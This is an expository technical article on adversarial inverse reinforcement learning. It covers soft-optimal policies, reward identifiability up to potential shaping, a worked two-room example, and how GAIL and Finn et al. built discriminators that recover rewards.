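# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: when it recovers the expert's policy and reward

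## Rewards, soft-optimal policies and adversarial training

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a decision-maker's reward from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns the highest total reward. For chess, the programmer can easily write a reward that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows exactly what reward to write for driving a car or clearing a table, but many people can demonstrate these tasks, and inverse reinforcement learning uses their demonstrations.

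Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The method is meant to recover an expert's reward from behaviour alone. It trains a classifier and an imitator against each other. The classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to behave in ways that the classifier cannot tell from the expert's. The hope is that the imitator ends up acting as the expert does and that the expert's reward can then be read off the classifier.

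The answer matters wherever people reveal preferences that they could not easily state. A traveller cannot say how many extra minutes of driving a flatter or prettier road is worth, but researchers can infer this from a few million trips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this idea. Its developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

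### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Transitions are deterministic if taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and random otherwise.

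A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

A policy also determines where the decision-maker spends its time. The occupancy ρ(s,a) is the discounted share of time spent in state s taking action a:

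ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1; some authors leave it out. Occupancy lets us write a policy's expected discounted reward over an endless future as a weighted average of rewards, Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), divided by 1 − γ. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an older theorem that policies and valid occupancies match one to one. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s recovers the policy in every state the policy reaches. An imitator that reproduces the expert's occupancy therefore also reproduces the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches.

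### The entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation

In the model described so far, there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. This makes it hard to infer the reward from an expert's behavior. If an expert always turns left, we can infer that left is at least as good as right, but not how much better it is. A reward that is the same everywhere would fit this expert equally well, since it makes every action optimal. Real demonstrators also don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

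Most of the theory behind AIRL therefore assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and reaches log 2, about 0.693, for an even choice between two. The expert maximises

the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

The policy that does so is the soft-optimal policy. Write V(s) for the best achievable total from state s, and Q(s,a) for the total from taking action a first and acting soft-optimally afterwards:

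Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

What remains is the choice of probabilities within a single state. Call them q(a). They should maximise Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a), subject to summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 = η, where η is the multiplier for the constraint and is the same for every action. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), and dividing by the total gives

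π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

To find the value of the maximum, put this back into the objective. For every action, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals log Σ_b exp Q(s,b), so the average over actions equals it as well. Hence

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

This is the soft Bellman equation (strictly, the equation together with the definition of Q). The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum where this one has the log-sum-exp, which is a smoothed maximum: it is never below the largest Q and never above it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. Taking logs of the policy now gives the identity on which the rest of the theory leans:

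log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, A(s,a), which measures how good an action is relative to the state's overall value. We can estimate it from how often the expert takes each action, without knowing the reward or the transition rule.

For any given reward, these equations have exactly one solution. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Changing every input of a log-sum-exp by at most d changes the output by at most d, so each update reduces the largest difference between two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore make all candidates converge to the same solution. A reward thus determines one soft-optimal policy, but many rewards share the same policy, as Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) stress in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement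 Learning*.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people value unpredictability for its own sake. Economists have long explained the same formulas another way. They assume that the expert always picks the single best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random component that the expert sees and the observer does not. If those components follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the observer sees exactly the probabilities above. Kang proves that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two accounts. The entropy bonus is therefore best read as a convenient model of noisy choice, but it is still an assumption, because log π no longer equals Q − V if the expert's noise has some other shape.

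### Two rooms

In a small example, an expert moves between two rooms. From either room, action 1 always leads to room 1 and action 2 always leads to room 2. Each step in room 1 earns a reward of 1 and each step in room 2 earns 0, whichever action the expert takes. The discount factor is 0.9.

Because the actions work the same way from either room, the two values differ only by the reward on the spot, so V(1) − V(2) = 1. The soft Bellman equation for room 1 reads

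V(1) = 1 + log( exp 0.9V(1) + exp 0.9V(2) ) = 1 + 0.9 V(1) + log(1 + exp(−0.9)).

The last term is 0.341. Solving gives V(1) = 1.341/0.1, or about 13.41, and V(2) is about 12.41. Everything else follows by substitution.

| Current room | Action | Q | V | Soft advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.07 | 13.41 | −0.341 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.17 | 13.41 | −1.241 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.07 | 12.41 | −0.341 | 0.711 |
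| 2 | 2 | 11.17 | 12.41 | −1.241 | 0.289 |

The expert heads for room 1 about 71% of the time. In ordinary reinforcement learning the best action has advantage zero, but here even the better action has a negative soft advantage, because V includes the entropy bonus from the present choice and Q does not.

An expert who starts in room 1 has an occupancy of 0.740 there, which is 0.1 for the first step plus 0.9 × 0.711 for all later steps. The total of 13.41 therefore splits into 7.40 of reward and 6.01 of entropy bonus. Staying in room 1 forever would earn 10 in reward and no bonus, so the soft-optimal expert gives up 2.60 in reward to gain 6.01 in bonus.

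The expert's choices depend on differences in value, not on the overall level of the values. Computing V by repeated updating, with both values starting at zero, shows this. The first update gives 1.69 and 0.69. Their difference is already the correct 1, so the policy is already right, but the level needs about seventy updates to come within 0.01 of 13.41.

An observer who sees only the choices can compute log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9, which is the difference between the two Q values. A hard-optimal expert would choose room 1 every time, so the observer could not recover this difference from its choices. If the observer also knows that reward depends only on the room, then 0.9 must be γ times V(1) − V(2). This gives V(1) − V(2) = 1, so the reward in room 1 is 1 higher than in room 2. Without that knowledge, the 0.9 could instead be a direct reward for taking action 1.

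Random transitions would change the figures. Suppose each action fails one time in five and leads to the other room. The two actions' chances of reaching room 1 now differ by 0.6 instead of 1, the Q values differ by 0.54, and the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.632. The reward is unchanged, but the expert's behaviour is less decisive because its choice of action has less effect on which room it reaches.

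So far the entropy bonus has had weight 1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a general weight λ, which changes the formulas to V = λ log Σₐ exp(Q/λ) and λ log π = Q − V. A large λ makes the action probabilities nearly equal, and as λ falls to zero the policy concentrates on the best action. In the two rooms, the probability of action 1 is 0.611 for λ = 2 and 0.858 for λ = 0.5. But an expert with λ = 1 and a reward of 2 in room 1 would also choose it with probability 0.858. Multiplying all rewards and λ by the same positive number never changes the policy, so an observer cannot infer the scale of the reward from behaviour without knowing λ. AIRL sets λ = 1, which fixes the scale by convention.

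### Telling two sources apart

The adversarial half of AIRL comes from the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to produce realistic images and other data. The network has two learned functions, a generator that turns random noise into samples and a discriminator that takes a real or generated sample x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Training alternates between one or more steps that improve the discriminator's accuracy and a step that changes the generator to lower that accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with both improving until the fakes pass as genuine. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real data, and the generator is the imitator's policy acting in the environment.

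What would a perfect discriminator output? Let p be the distribution of real samples and q the distribution of generated ones, and suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of both. Its score is the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. A particular x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

With no restriction on the shape of D, its value at one point puts no constraint on its value at another, so each point can be maximised separately. The derivative is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

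D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. The log-odds of the best classifier, log(D/(1 − D)), equal log p(x) − log q(x). Training a classifier is therefore a way to measure the ratio between two densities using only samples, without a formula for either density.

In the two-room example, a classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's choices within one room from those of an imitator who tosses a fair coin. For action 1 it outputs 0.711/(0.711 + 0.5) = 0.587, with log-odds of 0.352. For action 2 it outputs 0.366, with log-odds of −0.548. Subtracting log 2 from each log-odds value removes the effect of the imitator's known probability and gives the expert's soft advantages, −0.341 and −1.241. Recovering these advantages is the basic reason to expect a classifier to reveal anything about rewards.

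If a classifier classifies whole state-action pairs, its log-odds depend on how much time the expert and the coin-tosser spend in each state, as well as on the actions they choose there. If both start in room 1, the expert's occupancy there is 0.740 and the coin-tosser's is 0.55, so the log-odds for action 1 in room 1 rise from 0.352 to 0.649. The extra 0.297 comes from the difference in occupancy and disappears only when the occupancies are equal.

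When p = q, the best classifier outputs 1/2 for every sample, so its log-odds are zero everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the game's only optimum when both sides have unlimited capacity. This result is ideal for generating images but a problem for learning a reward, because a constant 1/2 gives no information about preferences. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason an ordinary discriminator cannot serve as the reward after training. AIRL avoids the problem by including the imitator's action probabilities in the discriminator's formula, so the learned part must still vary between actions when the output is 1/2.

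### Copying, explaining and recovering

"Learning from an expert" can mean at least three things, and a method may succeed at one while failing at the next.

The least demanding goal is to copy the policy. Ho and Ermon argue for stopping there because a reward explains behaviour without specifying how to act, extracting a policy from it takes further computation, and researchers had often judged inverse reinforcement learning by the quality of the resulting actions anyway. The most direct way to copy a policy is to fit the expert's action in each state as an ordinary prediction task, but this tends to need a lot of data, because a small early error leads the imitator into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning, instead uses a discriminator to match the imitator's occupancy to the expert's.

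A second goal is to find any reward for which the expert's policy π is soft-optimal. This takes almost no work, because the reward log π(a|s) qualifies. With this reward, V = 0 in every state solves the soft Bellman equation, since the exponentials are just the action probabilities and sum to 1, and the soft-optimal policy is π. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. In each of the two rooms, the reward is −0.341 for action 1 and −1.241 for action 2, and it fits the expert's choices perfectly.

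The trivial reward does not depend on the room, however. Suppose we swap the doors, so that action 1 now leads to room 2. An expert who wants to be in room 1 will switch to taking action 2 with probability 0.711. A learner trained from scratch on the trivial reward will still take action 1 with probability 0.711, and will spend most of its time in room 2, where the true reward is zero. The trivial reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policy in the original building but not in the altered one.

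The most demanding goal is to recover the true reward, which is possible only up to a constant. Adding 5 to the reward in both rooms raises both values by 50 and changes no choice, in this building or any other, so long as the process never ends. The learner can therefore at best determine that the reward in room 1 is 1 higher than in room 2, not whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. Cao and colleagues explain that a reward that fits people's behavior is enough to imitate them in their current environment, but predicting what they will do after the environment changes requires the reward they actually face. Economists meet the same problem when they forecast the effect of a tax that no government has yet tried.

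Success at the easier goals can be mistaken for success at the third. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a discriminator to separate demonstration answers from a language model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness and length, and then trained the model on the discriminator's score. The model had already been fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and the extra training raised its win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%, as judged by another language model. The score is therefore a useful training signal, but the experiment can't show whether the third goal was met, because a different language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations and there was no known reward behind them to compare with the score. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for that third goal, to recover a reward that a learner could optimise from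 scratch in a changed environment.

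## What an expert's behaviour reveals about the reward

No algorithm can learn more about a reward than the expert's behaviour reveals, and engineers met this limit long before machine learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost function for which a given steering rule is optimal. There may be many such functions or none. He gave a complete analysis for systems with linear dynamics, one control input, a quadratic cost and a steering rule that is a fixed linear function of the state. One example is an autopilot that turns a ship's rudder in proportion to the ship's drift. Its cost might be the squared drift plus some multiple of the squared rudder angle, and the inverse problem is to find which multiples would make this autopilot optimal.

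Economists worked on related problems in the 1970s. Russell (1998) brought the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, which cites the economists Thomas Sargent and John Rust. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the existence of so many such rewards "degeneracy". The simplest is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Ruling out constant rewards does not help much, because a reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action also makes the expert optimal, without indicating what the expert is trying to achieve.

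Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. Suppose an expert in the two-room example always walks to room 1, and the reward depends only on the room and lies between −1 and 1. The method then picks a reward of 1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2. It would pick the same values if the true rewards were 1 and 0, or 0.1 and 0, so the answer depends more on the chosen bounds than on the expert. Rawat and Rust also relay an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that such methods assume the demonstrations are clearly the best behaviour under a single reward, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

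### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered rewards from the programmer's side. Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, but the wrong extras can change what it learns to do. In the two rooms, a programmer might add a bonus of 2 for each walk from room 2 to room 1. A learner that ignores entropy can earn a discounted total of 10 by staying in room 1, but it can now earn 14.7 by walking back and forth, collecting 1 and then 2 repeatedly, so it never settles in room 1.

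The cure is to charge for leaving. Give each state a potential Φ(s), and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over a whole run, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term cancels except the first, which depends only on the starting state. The learner doesn't control where it starts, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. With Φ = 2.22 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, the learner still receives 2 for entering room 1, but it loses 2.22 when it leaves and 0.22 for each step it stays, so it no longer gains by going back and forth.

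This argument does not depend on the transition rule, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive number can make the learner's policy suboptimal.

By the theorem, two rewards that differ by potential shaping produce the same optimal behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from that behaviour which one the expert has. If the expert always takes the single best action, the ambiguity is greater, because in one fixed environment many rewards that are not related by shaping, such as a constant reward, also share an optimal policy.

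### What noisy choices add

A soft-optimal expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the constant-reward example is misleading, because under the maximum-entropy model a constant reward cannot explain every behaviour. If every state offers the same number of actions, a constant reward makes the expert choose each action with equal probability. The 71% expert in the two rooms does not choose evenly, so its reward cannot be constant.

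What the observer gains is a set of exact differences. The identity log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) holds for every action in a state, and subtracting it for one action from the same identity for another removes V:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after work that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. They were partly trying to reduce computation. The usual way to estimate a reward was to guess one, solve the whole decision problem, compare the solution with the data and guess again. Hotz and Miller instead estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to avoid solving the problem again for each guess.

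They worked with random payoffs, not with an entropy bonus. In that model, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, the expert takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the random payoff. It leads to the same formulas as the entropy bonus because of a property of the Gumbel distribution. If ε(a) is a Gumbel variable with mean zero, the probability that Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x is exp(−exp(Q(s,a) − c − x)), where c is about 0.577. For independent payoffs, the probability that all the totals are below x is the product of these terms:

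exp(−exp(−c − x) Σₐ exp Q(s,a)) = exp(−exp(V(s) − c − x)), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

The best total is therefore another Gumbel variable, with mean V(s), and this average is the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation.

Kang also derives where the entropy comes from. Whichever action the expert chooses, the average total given that choice is V(s). The average random payoff of a chosen action is therefore V(s) − Q(s,a), which equals −log π(a|s). In the two rooms, the expert's random payoff averages 0.341 when it takes action 1 and 1.241 when it takes action 2, because it needs a larger random payoff to choose the worse room. Weighting these by 0.711 and 0.289 gives 0.601 per step, which is the entropy of the policy. Over an endless future this adds up to 6.01, the same as the entropy bonus calculated earlier.

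The same quantity can mean different things in models that share formulas. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add a third model to the family, the recursive logit model of how drivers choose routes, and warn against treating the quantities in these models as interchangeable. In the two-room example, if someone locks room 2, the expert stays in room 1 and earns 10. If the random payoffs are real benefits, the lock lowers the expert's total from 13.41 to 10, but if they are only error, it raises the total from 7.40 to 10. The same data and fitted model fit both interpretations, so they cannot show whether the lock helps or harms the expert.

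Ziebart and colleagues brought the model into machine learning in 2008 and revised it in 2010. They began with features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as minutes spent on motorways. Many policies match the expert's average features, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data. Solving this problem with Lagrange multipliers gives the soft-optimal policy for a reward that is a sum of the features weighted by the multipliers. Training raises a feature's weight when the expert has more of that feature than the model, and lowers it when the expert has less.

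The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness from the environment, so the modelled expert favours risk too much. For example, if one action leads to a state worth 1 and another leads to a state worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, then without discounting a soft-optimal expert is indifferent and picks each action half the time. The 2008 model values the gamble at log(½e⁰ + ½e²) = 1.43 instead of 1, so its expert picks the gamble 61% of the time. The 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the expert's own choices. The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

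### Every reward that fits a policy

Differences in Q do not determine the reward, because the choice probabilities do not show how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards. By Kang's account, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, for a known transition rule and discount factor, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the next state. So the noise in the expert's choices removes all the ambiguity except potential shaping, which no amount of data can remove.

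Cao and colleagues give the result in a form that lists every consistent reward. Fix the transition rule, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight λ, and take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Their Theorem 1 states that for every function v of the state there is exactly one reward that has v as its soft-optimal value function and π as its soft-optimal policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) v(s').

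To prove it, start with this reward and test whether v solves the soft Bellman equation. Adding the discounted value of the next state cancels the last term, so the candidate Q is

Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

Its smoothed maximum is

λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is a solution, and since the soft Bellman equation has only one, v is the value function. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q − v)/λ), which is π. (Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness step differently, by applying Jensen's inequality at the states where a rival solution differs most from v.)

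The formula above covers every reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy. Any such reward r has a value function v, and the two satisfy λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s). Rearranging this equation to solve for r gives the formula.

The behaviour determines the first term and leaves v completely free. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one per state. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, the policy determines 400 combinations of the 500 rewards and leaves 100 numbers free. One of these is the harmless constant, since raising v by the same amount everywhere raises every reward equally. The other 99 can change what a learner does in a new environment. More demonstrations make the estimate of π more accurate but do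 not reduce the number of free values. The problem also arises beyond finite tables, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general state and action spaces.

The theorem also means that a perfect fit is no evidence for the model, because any policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. For example, an expert who heads for room 1 with probability 0.711 from room 1 and 0.5 from room 2 fits perfectly. The model is testable only if the reward is restricted. If the reward depends on the room alone, the two actions differ only in where they lead, so the expert must choose with the same probabilities from both rooms. The expert above would therefore refute the restricted model.

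### Three rewards for the same expert

The two-room example has four rewards and two free numbers, the values of the rooms. Fixing the value of room 2 at 12.41 removes the freedom to add the harmless constant, and varying the value of room 1 then gives all the remaining possibilities. The table shows three of them. Each makes the expert take action 1 with probability 0.711 from either room. The last column gives the probability of action 1 after the door swap from the earlier example.

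| v(1) | Reward: room 1, action 1 | Reward: room 1, action 2 | Reward: room 2, action 1 | Reward: room 2, action 2 | Action 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.289 |
| 12.41 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.711 |
| 11.41 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.937 |

The first row is the true reward. The second row is the trivial reward log π plus a constant, which belongs to an expert who cares only about taking action 1. The expert in the third row prefers room 2 by one point, but likes action 1 so much that it keeps going into room 1. In general, if d is v(1) − v(2), the reward gives d for being in room 1 and 0.9(1 − d) for taking action 1. Raising d increases the reward for the room and reduces the reward for the action, and these changes offset each other, so the expert's choices stay the same.

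After the swap, the three experts go to room 1 with probabilities 0.711, 0.289 and 0.063. Their rewards differ by potential shaping. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem that shaping is safe in every environment, because the theorem applies when the shaping is attached to the room the expert arrives in, and the table attaches it to the action. Adding shaping with Φ = 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2 turns the first row into the second. It subtracts 1 for being in room 1 and adds 0.9 for arriving there. If the 0.9 stays attached to arriving, it moves to action 2 when the doors swap, and the expert's behaviour adapts correctly. But the table records it as a reward for action 1, because that action led to room 1 in the original building. Writing the reward as a function of state and action therefore makes it depend on where the doors originally led.

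Researchers call all such rewards together the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the same difficulty, that rewards in this set can lead to different policies in a new environment. Narrowing the set requires information beyond the record of the expert's behaviour. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, and Cao and colleagues show that observing the expert under two different discount factors can also be enough. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state was enough in the two rooms, but it is not enough in every environment.

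### Where the expert never goes

All of this assumes that the observer knows the expert's probabilities in every state. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so from a long enough record the observer can learn the probabilities in any state the expert keeps returning to. The observer learns nothing about a state the expert cannot reach. If the building also had a storeroom with no door from either room, its reward could be 100 or −100 without affecting the expert's choices, unless someone later added a door.

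A state that the expert leaves once and never re-enters is only slightly more informative. Suppose the expert starts in an entrance hall and cannot go back. Its first move shows how it compares the ways out, but adding the same number to every reward in the hall changes no decision. So the observer can't compare the hall's reward with those of the rooms, even if the reward depends only on the state.

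Real records are short, so they also miss actions that the expert could take but rarely does. An action with a soft advantage of −10 turns up about once in 22,000 visits. If an action never appears in 1,000 visits to a state, the observer can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.003 and its soft advantage below −5.8, but cannot tell whether the advantage is −6 or −600. For example, a record of careful driving contains no crashes, so an observer cannot tell from it whether the driver considers a crash ten times or a million times worse than arriving late. Some of the theory avoids this problem by assuming the learner can ask the expert what it would do in any state. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli note that most work on the feasible set has made this assumption, and they study the case where the learner has only a fixed record.

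## From generative adversarial networks to inverse reinforcement learning in 2016

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms before 2016 solved the whole decision problem again for every guess at the reward, which was too slow for large problems such as controlling a simulated humanoid. Two constructions from 2016 replaced this loop by training a classifier and a learner against each other. Ho and Ermon used this training to copy the expert's policy and then discarded the classifier. A second group, led by Chelsea Finn, changed the classifier's formula so that it would contain a reward after training.

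### From rewards to occupancies

Ho and Ermon start from a standard maximum-entropy problem. They look for a reward r under which the expert does well compared with the best that any policy could do, and they subtract a convex penalty ψ(r) to discourage implausible rewards. Their paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, the problem is to maximise over r

Σ ρ_E r − max_π [ Σ ρ_π r + H(π) ] − ψ(r),

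where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancies of the expert and the learner, the sums run over all state-action pairs, and H(π) is the learner's average entropy. This is a game over the quantity

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r),

which the reward should make large and the policy should make small. The quantity is concave in the reward and convex in the learner's occupancy, so the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter. If the reward is chosen second, the learner's problem is to minimise

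−H(π) + max_r [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ].

The reward now appears only inside the second term, which measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the expert's. Learning a reward and then optimising it therefore gives the same policy as matching occupancies directly, and the penalty ψ determines how to measure the mismatch.

With no penalty, any mismatch lets the second term grow without limit, so the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly. The rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers for this requirement. Exact matching is useless with real data because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid every missing pair. Older methods restrict the reward to weighted sums of a few chosen features. These methods scale better, but they can fail to imitate an expert whose reward is not such a sum.

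Ho and Ermon chose a penalty between these extremes. It allows any positive reward and charges r − log(1 − exp(−r)) for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the expert visits it. For a single pair, the quantity to maximise becomes

(ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ρ_E [ r − log(1 − exp(−r)) ] = ρ_E log(1 − exp(−r)) − ρ_π r.

Now write D for 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side turns into

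ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D),

and this is exactly the score of a classifier that gives probability D that the pair came from the expert. (Their own D is the probability that it came from the learner.) The reward is −log(1 − D), so it is high where the classifier takes the learner for the expert.

The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it gives

KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m) − 2 log 2,

where m is the average of the two occupancies and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when p and m are equal. The two divergences add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises this quantity, minus an entropy bonus with weight λ, by alternating between classifier updates and policy updates.

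GAIL copied experts well in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, where each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. With four demonstrations of a one-legged hopper, GAIL scored 3,614 and the expert 3,571, while direct prediction of the expert's actions scored 51. On a humanoid with 80 demonstrations, GAIL scored 10,201, the expert 9,575 and direct prediction 1,397. Direct prediction needed less data on one task, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

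### Why the GAIL discriminator ends up flat

When the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, the best classifier D outputs 1/2 for every state-action pair, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.693 everywhere. A new learner trained on this reward would not learn to favor any action over another, even in the original environment.

Earlier in training, the classifier carries information only about how the current learner differs from the expert. In the two-room example, the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.711. Against a learner who takes action 1 with probability 0.5, a classifier that compares choices within a room gives action 1 log-odds that are 0.9 higher than those of action 2. The gap is 0.28 against a learner who takes action 1 with probability 0.65 and zero against a perfect copy of the expert, even though the expert's preferences are the same in all three cases.

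An entropy bonus changes this slightly. Suppose the expert and learner face a single choice between two options, which the expert picks with probabilities 0.711 and 0.289, and λ is 1. The learner settles at 0.572 and 0.428, where the bonus for being more random balances the penalty for being easier to detect. The classifier is no longer flat, as it outputs 0.554 and 0.403, but the resulting rewards differ by only 0.29. This matches the learner's compromise rather than the expert's behaviour, which would require a difference of 0.9. Ho and Ermon used no bonus on eight of their nine tasks.

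Ho and Ermon designed their method for imitation, so none of this is a fault in it. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that they did not analyse the learned reward.

### Putting the learner's probabilities into the discriminator

The best discriminator is p/(p + q), where p is the expert's distribution and q is the learner's. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) noticed that an ordinary discriminator has to learn q even when it is already known. In image generation, q is usually hard to calculate, but a learner's policy gives an explicit probability for every action, so the programmer can insert q into the formula and leave only p to be learned.

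They applied this to whole trajectories. A trajectory τ is a complete run of states and actions, and R(τ) is its total reward under the learned reward function. The discriminator is

D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)), with p̃(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z.

The form of p̃ comes from the 2008 maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. This is an energy-based model whose energy is minus the reward. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

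The discriminator is optimal when p̃ = p, whatever the learner does. At the end of training, q = p too, so D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But the learned part, p̃, equals the expert's trajectory distribution, which is far from uniform. Finn and colleagues suggest that training may also be more stable because the target for p̃ stays fixed as the learner improves.

### The learner as an importance sampler

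The usual way to fit the maximum-entropy model is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the average of R(τ) − log Z over expert trajectories. Writing ∂R for the derivative of R with respect to the reward's parameters, the gradient is

E_p[∂R] − Σ p̃(τ) ∂R(τ).

It raises the reward of trajectories the expert takes and lowers the reward of those the model predicts. The second term is hard to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory. Even in the two rooms, there are about 10³⁰ different walks of 100 moves.

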